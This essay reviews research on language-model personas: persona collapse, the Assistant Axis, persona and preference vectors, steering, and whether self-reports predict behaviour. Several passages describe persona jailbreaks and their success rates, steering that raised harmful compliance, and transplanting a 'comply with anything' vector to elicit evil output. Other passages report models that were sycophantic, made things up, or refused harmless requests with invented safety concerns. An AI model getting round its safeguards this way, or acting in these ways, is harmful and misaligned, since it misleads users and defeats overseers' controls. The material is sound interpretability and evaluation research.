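Zhou and colleagues' survey experiment shows how small the benefit of demographic information can be. Their control prompt still described an adult living in the United States and left out only the group attribute, such as religious attendance or marital status. After they calibrated the models' probabilities, adding the attribute reduced four models' prediction error by 0.006 to 0.015 on a scale where the distance from a coin toss to a perfect match was 0.111. When the human data showed a clear difference between groups, the models got its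 direction right 57–70% of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed on it 95% of the time.

In six of eight comparisons between versions of a model, the version whose answers changed most with the persona matched people less well, mainly because its probabilities were too extreme. Calibration removed nearly all of this disadvantage, but it could not correct a difference between groups that was in the wrong direction. Song and colleagues found that persona prompts moved questionnaire answers in the human direction, but not the probabilities of realistic replies, which is another reason not to treat responsiveness to a persona as accuracy.

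### When many personas give similar answers

A set of personas can each look convincing and still be much less varied than a group of people. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, call this persona collapse. They gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and had them fill in the 44-item Big Five questionnaire, judge 131 moral scenarios and introduce themselves. For the Big Five, they compared the answers with those of 2,058 Americans using three measures:

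- **Coverage** is the share of human respondents who have at least one simulated person nearby, where "nearby" depends on how close other humans are.
- **Uniformity** is about 0.5 for points scattered at random and approaches 1 when they form tight clusters.
- **Complexity** estimates how many independent dimensions the answers vary along.

The human respondents scored 0.57 for uniformity and 14.4 for complexity. Seven of the eight models were more clustered, with uniformity scores of 0.65 to 0.91, and varied along only about 5 to 7 dimensions. MiniMax-M2-Her scored 0.50 for uniformity and 22.3 for complexity but covered only 6% of the human respondents, so its personas varied in ways that people do not. Adding more personas led to little improvement.

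Some of the clustering may come from the prompts, which set each Big Five trait to low, neutral or high, whereas people vary continuously. But Qwen3-32B's answers also formed separate clusters when it received profiles of the real respondents, so the design of the prompts is probably not the whole explanation.

The models that followed their assigned traits most faithfully also exaggerated them. In every model where the assigned and measured levels correlated above 0.9, personas assigned high and low levels of a trait differed by more than 6 standard deviations, and in Qwen3-32B by 13.7. Xiao and colleagues compare this with typical differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between human groups, but those groups were not chosen for their traits. The top and bottom thirds of a bell curve differ by about 4 standard deviations, measured within each third, so the models still exaggerate, but by much less than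 the comparison suggests.

How much a model's personas collapse into similar answers depends on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model finetuned for role-play, gave the middle answer to 83.7% of the personality items but used the widest range of answers on the moral scenarios. Qwen3-4B covered the human personality data best, yet all 1,144 of its personas gave the same answer on 17 of the moral scenarios. In self-introductions, the models mentioned their assigned gender 89% of the time but their social class only 23% of the time.

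Xiao and colleagues compared the personas with one another and with people, but not with the same models without a persona. Their results therefore can't show whether a model gives the same answer in different roles because of its default persona. A model might give the middle answer because its default persona is moderate, or because it fails to follow a description with 26 parts.

### A strong default or a failed role

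A model's success in playing a role mainly shows that a prompt can steer it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model's default persona may be strong enough to override the prompt, or the model may be unable to follow the prompt.

An experiment could separate these by checking whether the model understood the role and whether it adopted the parts that don't conflict with its default. Suppose we suspect that two models are cautious by default, and we ask each to play a reckless retired sailor from Norway. The results on held-out questions might look like this:

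| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious advice with no persona prompt | 80% | 80% |
| Cautious advice across wordings of a neutral role | 78–82% | 78–82% |
| Cautious advice as the sailor | 75% | 75% |
| Cautious advice when predicting what such a sailor would say | 10% | 72% |
| Mentions of the sea or Norway where they would fit | 90% | 20% |

Both models resist the role equally, and only the last two rows distinguish them. Model A can predict what the sailor would say and takes on the rest of the character, so its resistance is better explained by a strong default. Model B has failed at the role, so its 75% is weak evidence of how strong its caution is.

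Each role also needs repeated samples. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente separately measure how much a model's answers to a moral questionnaire differ between roles and how much they vary within one role. If the answers are nearly the same between roles and steady within each, the model may be keeping to one persona throughout. If they vary as much within a role as between roles, the model isn't maintaining distinct characters. MiniMax-M2-Her came close to this in its self-introductions, where only 17% of the variation in language was between personas. A role may fade over a conversation, so the test would be worth repeating late in one. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) built dialogues of more than 100 rounds to measure such effects.

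Refusals should be counted separately from cautious answers. On the attitude questionnaires in Luz de Araujo and Roth's study, GPT-4 refused 22.82% of the time as Rosa Luxemburg and 97.85% of the time as the Austrian politician Jörg Haider, although its stated reason, that it couldn't answer as a real person, applied equally to both. Gemma-7B refused 28.73% of requests as a "black person" and 3.00% as an "african-american person". Counting these refusals as cautious answers would make the model's default persona look stronger for some roles than for others, when the model may be reacting to particular words.

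Model A's caution could still be a narrow rule against giving users dangerous advice, whatever role it plays. We could test this by having the sailor make choices that can't hurt anyone, such as how much to bet in a card game played for matchsticks. If the sailor bets everything at cards but still recommends a doctor for every cough, the model probably has a rule about advice. If the sailor also bets timidly, caution is more likely to be a trait of the default persona.

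## Checking an inferred persona against the model's activations

Researchers may not be able to tell from responses alone whether a model has a cautious persona or only a narrow rule about advice. If the model's weights are public, they can also examine its activations, the internal numbers from which it computes each response. If a trait inferred from responses matches a pattern in the activations, and changing the pattern changes the behaviour, the trait is less likely to be an artefact of one questionnaire or set of prompts. This evidence is not fully independent of the responses, because researchers still need them to work out what a pattern means.

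### Directions, probes and steering

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation, and updates the list at every layer. In Gemma-3-27B the list has 5,376 numbers, so each activation is a point in a 5,376-dimensional space. A direction in that space is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results gives the activation's projection, which measures how far it lies along the direction. In two dimensions, for example, the activation (3, 1) has a projection of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 on the direction (0.6, 0.8).

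The simplest way to find a direction for a trait is to compare averages. The method in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) starts from a description of a trait such as evil, generates prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

A linear probe instead finds a direction by fitting. The researcher chooses weights w and a constant b so that w · x + b, where x is the activation, comes as close as possible to some known quantity, such as the utility of a task. If the probe also works on new tasks, the activations contain information about that quantity, though the model may not use it.

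Steering tests whether the direction affects behaviour. The researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model is running:

x ← x + αv

In the two-number example, α = 2 moves the activation from (3, 1) to (4.2, 2.6) and its projection from 2.6 to 4.6. When Anthropic steered two small open models along the direction for sycophancy, the models began to flatter the user. The evil direction also became active before an evil response started, so it could serve as a warning. However, the researchers produced those responses with system prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait, so the result is about instructed changes, not the default persona.

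### The default persona among 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default persona's position among many assigned ones. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and leviathan, and asked the model the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A judge model discarded responses that did not express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. For the default persona, they asked the same questions with no system prompt and with four bland ones such as "Respond as yourself".

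They then applied principal component analysis to the role averages. In all three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), the first component ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, analysts and consultants. The default persona lay close to the professional end. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from an end of the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine.

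The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the default persona minus the average for the fully played roles. It points in roughly the same direction as the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model.

The activations also suggest how the three models' default personas differ. Out of 240 traits, the closest to the default were calm and methodical for Gemma, pensive and educational for Qwen, and strategic, patient and diplomatic for Llama. These matches are relative to a cast that includes pirates and zealots, and most ordinary people would seem calm and methodical by comparison.

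Steering experiments support the interpretation of the axis. When models prompted to act as a debugger or an economist were steered away from the Assistant end, they were more likely to respond as if they were not AIs. Qwen, as an economist, wrote that it had been born in São Paulo. When steered further, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical prose. Steering towards the Assistant end reduced harmful responses to jailbreaks that rely on a persona. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time.

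### What movement along the axis means

The models moved away from the Assistant in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift, but much of it seems to be a reaction to the user's latest message, since its content explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis. If a persona is a steady way of responding to situations, a model that always becomes less businesslike when someone is distressed has not necessarily changed persona.

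Movement along the axis is partly correlated with harmful behaviour. The researchers assigned Qwen and the other models a role in the first turn, measured the response's position on the axis, and sent a harmful request in the second turn. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful replies was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for about 15–27% of the variation. Responses near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. At positions far from that end, the rate also depended on the role. Angel and demon were at similar distances, but models playing the demon complied more often.

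Lu and colleagues also tried preventing the movement. Their method, activation capping, raises an activation's projection to a threshold τ whenever it falls below τ. With τ set to 4, the activation in the earlier example would move 1.4 units along the direction. Capping reduced harmful responses to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on four capability benchmarks. This is better evidence than the correlation that position on the axis affects the model's responses, because the researchers changed the position while keeping the conversation the same.

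Three later studies limit how far the axis can serve as a general measure of the default persona. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, which lasted at most 15 turns, the models stayed close to the Assistant when coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations and reports substantial drift in some of them during long coding sessions. The drift appeared mostly in the models' tone and in how they described themselves. It often survived compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a session, but a single reminder of the intended persona largely reversed it. *ContextEcho* rated behaviour rather than activations, so both studies could be right about what they measured.

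The axis also differs between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, with 30 roles and 50 questions. Cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. The axes from two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.97, and those from two Swahili runs 0.89. Correcting for this noise would raise Swahili's similarity with English only to about 0.41. Machine translation could account for some of the gap, because nobody checked the translated prompts by hand. Even so, a threshold calibrated in English would have altered the model's ordinary state in all 30 other languages.

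The meaning of a direction can also change within a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe that separated true from false answers, then replayed a conversation in which the model discussed its own consciousness. The probe kept working on general science questions, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, scoring the false answers as more factual than the true ones. A projection onto the Assistant Axis at turn 15 may therefore not mean what it meant at turn 1, though nobody has shown that this axis reverses in the same way.

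### A direction fitted to the model's own choices

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* finds a preference vector without assigning the model a role, which avoids one weakness of the Assistant Axis. The researchers had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, which included real user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. From these choices they fitted a utility to each task. They then trained a linear probe on 4,000 of the tasks to predict the utility from the activations at the end of the user's message.

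On 1,000 tasks kept for testing, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. These correlations may partly reflect the topic of each task, for instance if a model liked fiction and disliked mathematics. When the researchers left a topic out of training and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872. A similar probe fitted to the output of a separate text-embedding model, which represents what a task is about, did worse in both tests.

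A sharper test keeps the task the same and changes how much the model should like it. The researchers put a ten-sentence biography in the prompt and changed only its last sentence, for example from finding talks on AI fascinating to finding them painfully dull. In 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen, the task matching the changed interest had the largest change in probe score of all 50 tasks.

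To test causation, the researchers added the direction to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from those describing the other. In Gemma, the probability of choosing the favoured task rose from about 1% to about 99% across the steering range. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. The researchers chose the range after seeing the results, but an effect this large does not depend on that choice.

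Steering failed in Qwen. The best layer produced a change of only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, and stronger steering did not help. This was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. Still, Qwen had the more accurate probe, which shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it can steer the model.

The direction may also represent something broader than preference, closer to general approval, with task choice as one result. It separates true statements from false ones in both models. In Gemma, steering along it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and steering against it made the model refuse harmless ones, citing invented safety concerns.

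### Predicting what an evil persona prefers

If the probe has found something the model uses to evaluate tasks, it might also work for other personas. The researchers prompted Gemma with six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist called Damien Kross, and fitted separate utilities to each one's choices. Kross's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the default persona's, so their preferences were slightly opposed.

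The researchers then ran the default's probe, with the same weights, on activations from Gemma reading the tasks under the evil prompt. If the probe could only reproduce the default's ratings, its predictions should also have had a slightly negative correlation with the evil persona's choices. The correlation was +0.243, so the activations must have changed in a way that reflects what the evil persona likes. This suggests that the two personas share some machinery for evaluating tasks but use it to favor different tasks.

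A related result supports this. Among responses that fulfilled a request, the probe scored harmless ones 4.52 points higher than harmful ones under the default persona, but 1.15 points lower under the evil persona. The ranking did not reverse for the text-embedding probe or for the preference probe in Qwen. It also did not reverse for the preference probe in Gemma at the end of the user's message, where the gap between harmful and harmless tasks only shrank.

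The transfer to the evil persona is weak. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variation in utilities. If the scores followed bell curves, the probe would put two tasks in the order that the evil persona prefers about 58% of the time, compared with roughly 83% for the default persona's preferences. The correlation's positive sign is interesting, but the correlation is too small to give good predictions.

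The other personas gave stronger results. For each of the 42 ordered pairs of personas, a probe trained on the first persona predicted the second's preferences better than the first persona's utilities did. But the probes remained strongly biased towards the personas they were trained on. Among the six assigned personas, a transferred probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona it was trained on and only 0.43 with those of the persona it was supposed to predict. The researchers found no comparable bias towards the Assistant in particular, which is some evidence against the idea that the same Assistant-like preferences underlie every role.

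Whether personas share machinery also seems to depend on how they were created. In Llama-3.1-8B, the default persona's probe transferred to eleven personas that had been trained into the weights. When the researchers finetuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist, transfer almost vanished, at −0.10 in one direction and +0.05 in the other. Model size, amount of training and network design all differ between these cases, so nobody yet knows which one matters.

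Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for shared machinery with a different method, a sparse autoencoder. This small network rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned set. Features are often easier to interpret than the individual numbers in an activation. The paper compared the features active in Gemma-3-4B when it replied as the Assistant, replied as one of four assigned personas (among them a janitor and a dog), and wrote stories about characters. In the middle layer, the Assistant shared 44 of the selected features with the assigned personas and 7 with the stories.

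Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design, because two-thirds of the messages to the Assistant and to the personas were identical apart from the persona prompt, while the requests for stories were entirely different. Steering gives better evidence. Strengthening certain early-layer features made a persona stop and comment, as the Assistant, on how it would play the part, even after it had already replied in character. An assigned persona in this model therefore looks more like a modified Assistant than a replacement for it.

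### Traits that models show, hide or resist

The studies so far concern one or two directions each. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, surveyed 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They built a persona vector for each trait from contrasting prompts, steered with increasing strength, and had a judge model score how strongly the responses expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. They sorted the traits into three groups:

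- **Natural** traits score at least 70 without steering and gain at most 10 points from it.
- **Steerable** traits score below 70 and gain at least 10.
- **Intractable** traits score below 70 and hardly gain, or the model will not produce the examples needed to build a vector.

| Domain | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to patients (17 traits) | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
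| General style and personality (19) | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Teaching young children (8) | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Working as an agent (9) | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

By default, both models were empathetic and trustworthy with patients and willing to admit uncertainty. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the 17 traits desirable, including all six natural traits. The traits that steering increased most included hyperbole, sycophancy and making things up.

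Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering acts on departures from the default more than on the default itself. This is partly a result of the scale, since a trait that starts at 95 can gain only 5 points and so could never count as steerable. A more useful test would be to subtract a default trait's vector and see whether the trait disappears, but the study did not do this systematically.

The natural group also depends very little on activations. A screen based almost entirely on the unsteered scores gave the same label as the full procedure for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss. It is also unclear what those scores describe. One of the agent items is a question about how the model "would proceed" when a colleague has stopped work, which encourages it to state good intentions, and what models say about themselves often doesn't match what they do. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, so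 it scored its own responses.

Activations add more information in the intractable group. gpt-oss refused every prompt that told it to be evil, so there were no examples from which to build a vector. Zeng and colleagues instead took the vector from a public version of the model finetuned to comply with anything, and added it to the original model. The average evil score rose as high as 62, with a standard deviation of 44, so the responses were probably split between very evil ones and refusals. In some cases the model began reasoning towards something harmful, then corrected itself and returned to its safety policy. A model can therefore be capable of expressing a trait that never appears in its unsteered responses. However, some of the effect could come from disrupting the model in general, since there was no comparison with random vectors of equal size.

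### Directions that form early in pretraining

The persona selection model implies that the raw materials of a default persona exist before post-training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, using 17 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining. A base model does not follow instructions, so they gave it a description of a character ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and a situation to continue. They used the continuations to build vectors for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

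The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. Earlier versions could not write well enough for the method to work, so the directions may have formed sooner. Humour was the exception and had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but vectors from early pretraining could steer the finished chat model. In a second model, Apertus-8B, the vectors were present in the earliest saved version, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, but early evil vectors had almost no effect on the finished model.

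During post-training, finetuning on example responses weakened only the impolite vector. The evil and sycophantic vectors weakened in the next stage, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse responses.

Developers try to keep most of these four traits out of the Assistant, so the traits' early origin is little direct evidence of where its helpfulness comes from. Lu and colleagues' experiment with base models addresses that question more directly. They took the Assistant Axis from post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama and used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards therapists, consultants and other helpful people, and away from religious callings. The base models evidently already had a representation of a helpful professional that was later reused in the Assistant, though the experiment doesn't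 show how much post-training added.

### Control without cause

Most of these directions come from assigned personas, which makes them less suited to studying the default persona. Subtracting one average from another removes whatever the two have in common. For example, if the activations measured only caution and formality, and the default persona scored 5 and 4 while the average role scored 5 and 1, the difference would be 0 for caution and 3 for formality. The resulting axis would capture the model's formality but miss its caution, because the model is cautious in every role. This method is most likely to cancel out the habits that persist whatever the prompt says. The preference vector avoids this problem, but it covers only choices between tasks.

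Steering has a limit of its own: a direction that can produce a trait need not be what normally produces it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason. For small changes, the effect of steering on the output is approximately Jv, where the matrix J describes how the later layers respond. If those layers ignore some direction v₀, then Jv₀ = 0 and

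J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

If later layers used only the first of a vector's two numbers, steering with (1, 0) and with (1, 5) would have identical effects, so the output could not show which vector was the model's own.

In experiments with two small models and five traits, adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering vector hardly changed the results. Vectors from two different extraction methods also had similar effects, although their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Two vectors that both do almost nothing would also have similar effects, so these results are convincing only for traits that steering clearly changed. Yoo and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. When they steered away from the Assistant, using a language's own axis instead of the English one raised the rate of harmful assistance by only 2.1 percentage points, even though the axes differed considerably.

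The preference vector shows most clearly that adding a direction can control a model's choices even if the model doesn't ordinarily rely on that direction to make them. When the researchers removed the vector's direction from Gemma's activations, the model made the same choice as before in 98–99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices, which is hard to explain because one direction out of 5,376 should rarely matter. The researchers think Gemma's choices depend on many directions at once, so removing this one has little effect.

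Transplanting activations is closer to what normally causes the model's behavior, because the model produced the activations itself. The researchers showed Gemma a pair of tasks in one order, copied the activations at the end of the message, and pasted them into a run with the order reversed. The choice flipped in 57% of cases. In a smaller test, it flipped about 84% of the time when the tasks were the same and 31% when they were unrelated, so the activations at that point partly encode which position to pick and partly which task. A comparable experiment for caution would take activations from a model's ordinary, unprompted advice and paste them into a run in which it was about to recommend the risky option.

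## Whether an inferred persona predicts later behaviour

Someone who infers that a model is cautious usually wants to predict what it will do in an untested situation. How accurate the prediction is depends on how much that situation differs from the ones that supplied the data. Answers to new questions in the same format are the easiest to predict. Responses to a concrete dilemma that involves the same values are harder to predict, and behaviour in an ordinary task where nobody asks about preferences, such as writing an essay, is harder still.

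### New questions in the same format

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the measurements from *Utility Engineering* with seven newer models. The outcomes came from four domains: followers of various religions saved from death, animals saved, people saved in various countries, and political policies. In each domain, they tested the fitted utilities on a held-out 5% of pairs.

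On average, 94.4% of the predictions were right, with at least 88.9% right in each of the 28 combinations of model and domain. Random guessing would be right half the time, which is easy to beat because most of these outcomes contain a number. The religion outcomes range from saving one person to saving 1,000. If they used six quantities equally often, a rule that picked the larger number and ignored the religion could be right about 92% of the time. The fitted utilities reached 98.6% accuracy.

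The policies are a better test because they have no quantities to compare. Accuracy on them was 92.1%. The models tended to favour policies such as a larger child tax credit and to reject a national abortion ban or a wider death penalty. Sorting the policies into a liked half and a disliked half, then guessing at random within each half, would give only 75% accuracy, so the utilities captured finer distinctions. However, the models had already compared each outcome in the test pairs with other outcomes, and a fitted utility gives no prediction for an outcome that the model has never compared with anything.

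In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured the preferences of five unnamed leading models in two formats. Each model chose between all 2,556 pairs of 72 entities that a user might donate to, then ranked 36 of the entities in a single response. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 for every model. As a control, the models were asked to put the same entities in alphabetical order. They did this almost perfectly, and the resulting order was unrelated to their preferences.

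### The same values in a concrete dilemma

A model that ranks truthfulness above privacy in the abstract may still keep someone's secret in a story where it has a reason to. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated and revealed value rankings of 24 models, using 16 values drawn from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published. The stated ranking came from asking the models to choose between pairs of values. The revealed ranking came from their choices between actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas, where each choice counted as a win for some values and a loss for others.

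When the models had to pick one of two answers in both parts, agreement between the rankings varied widely. The correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. Mahajan and colleagues then allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends" when the models compared abstract values, and left those answers out of the ranking. This model's correlation rose to about 0.7. With 16 values, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the relationship was detectable only after the answer options changed.

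This makes sense if many of the forced answers were arbitrary. Suppose a model strongly prefers truthfulness to creativity but has no preference between privacy and respect. A forced choice still makes it pick one, and that pick affects the ranking as much as the strong preference does.

The researchers also tried allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas, and the correlations fell to around zero or below for many models. This is poor evidence that the models acted against their values, because some gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma, which left few choices from which to rank their values. In the abstract comparisons, for example, sixteen values make 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 95% of them makes only six choices, and at least four values don't appear in any of those six.

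Which version predicts better depends on what the model will be doing. A model giving advice can say that the answer depends on the circumstances, but an agent deciding whether to send an email has no neutral option, so the forced dilemmas are closer to its situation.

Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*. They measured models' attitudes to risk in three ways. Models rated how likely they would be to do things such as take a skydiving class, chose between lotteries and certain payments, and responded to 508 dilemmas people had written about their own lives, including one about retraining for a new career. A judge model compared pairs of responses to the dilemmas and picked the one with the riskier advice. Of 54 models, they kept the 29 whose answers were competent and consistent enough to interpret.

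The survey, unlike the lotteries, predicted which models gave riskier advice. Each extra point on the survey's seven-point scale was associated with an increase of about 5 percentage points in how often a model recommended the riskier option (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 10). The relationship also held loosely for five newer models that were not used in the fit. The survey questions look absurd for a language model, and GPT-5.6 Terra's response included a note that it cannot take classes before it rated skydiving 3. Grok 4.20 rated skydiving 6, and its advice was also much riskier than Terra's.

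Models often treated small lotteries as arithmetic problems and took the option with the higher expected value. Their choices did differ when the prizes were larger, but those differences did not predict their advice either. This is further evidence that a model's caution about money may not extend to its other advice.

Earlier, Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models' ratings of their own impulsiveness often failed to predict their advice. Fish and colleagues used a survey that was closer to the behaviour it had to predict, and they excluded nearly half of their models because their weak or inconsistent answers would have blurred the relationship. When models reasoned the least, the survey no longer clearly predicted the advice they wrote.

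The most accurate predictions in this middle range come from Slama and colleagues. In separate queries, they asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to. The recommendations correlated with the models' own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91. The correlations are high partly because the questions are very similar. Slama and colleagues also acknowledged in the prompt that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

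Models often refused to give donation advice, and Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. All five models refused more often for entities they preferred less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. A user could therefore get less help with one charity than with another without knowing why.

In games, the model makes a move instead of recommending one. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates models' preferences from their answers to direct questions, then uses them to predict the final round of each game, where no later moves can complicate the choice. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself received. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied by game and model.

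### From self-descriptions to behavioural tasks

*The Personality Illusion* tests whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour in tasks that do not mention personality. Twelve instruction-tuned models filled in the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

- **Risk-taking.** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some win points and others lose them.
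- **Social bias.** It matches names from two social groups with pleasant and unpleasant words.
- **Honesty.** It answers factual questions and gives its confidence twice. One measure compares the confidence with the model's accuracy, and another compares the two ratings.
- **Sycophancy.** It answers a moral dilemma, then sees the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion.

The expected directions came from research on people. For example, agreeable people tend to conform more. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance.

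This is good evidence against reading a model's agreeableness score as we would a person's, but weaker evidence that the scores predict nothing. If there were no links, we would expect about 5% of those tested to be significant, not 24%. A link in the unexpected direction is also useful for prediction if it recurs, but it counts as a failure in the 52% figure.

Another limitation is that the researchers analysed each language model separately, across 27 combinations of prompt, temperature and repetition. The test therefore shows whether a model's behaviour varies with its self-description, but not whether the more agreeable of two models is also the more sycophantic. A model with a perfectly stable persona would describe itself and behave the same way in all 27 combinations, leaving no variation to correlate.

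*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, by the same group, addressed one possible cause of the failure, the breadth of the traits. It asked instead about the specific behaviour, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. When 11 models answered the questions and did the task in one conversation, their answers correlated with their behaviour at an average of 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. Similar questions do about as well with people. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.07, so the broad questionnaire was a poor measure for this purpose.

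The researchers then put the questions and the task in separate conversations. They also checked how well the self-reports and the behaviour each reproduced from one arrangement to the other:

| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations | Consistency of self-report | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
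| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The last two columns help explain the drop. Two noisy measurements can correlate only up to a limit that depends on how consistent each one is:

largest possible correlation ≈ √(consistency of self-report × consistency of behaviour)

For honesty the limit is √(0.81 × 0.45), or about 0.60, so a correlation of 0.53 is close to the maximum. For sycophancy the limit is zero because, although the models described themselves fairly consistently, their sycophancy in one arrangement did not predict their sycophancy in the other. No questionnaire could have predicted it either. Their sycophancy evidently depended on whether they could see their own earlier answers.

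For social bias, the correlation between models' stated intentions and their behaviour was −0.66, against a limit of about 0.71. The more firmly a model stated its intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its word-matching was. These figures are averages, and individual models varied a great deal. Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations.

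### Offering a model an outcome it prefers

People's preferences usually affect their effort as well as their choices. Someone who cares about elephants will probably work harder to win a prize for an elephant charity than for a charity they dislike. Zhou and Ackerman used the utilities they had already measured to test whether the same is true of language models.

Each model was told that it was in a competition and that, if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model wrote an essay, a grant abstract, an analysis of a technical incident or a translation from Chinese. For each comparison, it did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three judge models then compared the two pieces of work without seeing either outcome.

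The researchers ran three other comparisons through the same procedure, to check that the quality could change and that the judges would notice:

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

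The 95% confidence interval for the preferred outcomes was 48.7% to 53.6%, so an average effect much larger than 3 or 4 percentage points is unlikely. Preferred outcomes showed no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while encouragement produced a reliable advantage in 25. These percentages exclude ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and less preferred outcomes.

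Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several explanations. Encouragement improved the models' work, so they were not already doing their best. Letting them reason before writing essays made no difference. Larger gaps in utility did not reliably produce larger effects, although the estimate is imprecise. At the upper end of its confidence interval, going from the smallest gap to the largest would raise a win rate from 50% to about 63%.

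Encouragement is an imperfect comparison, however, because telling a model that its work must be excellent is an instruction about the work itself. The model responded partly by writing more, adding about 66 words to an incident analysis. A sponsor's donation gives the model a reason to do well without indicating what to change.

The harmful outcomes are harder to reconcile with the main result because they made the work worse, so the stakes can affect quality. One possible explanation is that the less preferred outcomes were rarely bad. In three of the four domains, they were smaller or less favoured rescues, such as saving one jellyfish, and a model has little reason to write a poor essay to prevent that. But the policy domain included outcomes that the models strongly rejected, and it also showed no significant trend. The harmful prompts may instead have triggered something close to a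 refusal. The researchers removed outright refusals, but a reluctant response could still be shorter and less careful.

The lack of an effect makes some of the biases found by utility measurements less worrying. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about these experiments, notes that the models valued people from sub-Saharan African countries much more highly than people from Western Europe. In these writing tasks, at least, such rankings did not make the models work harder for one group than for another.

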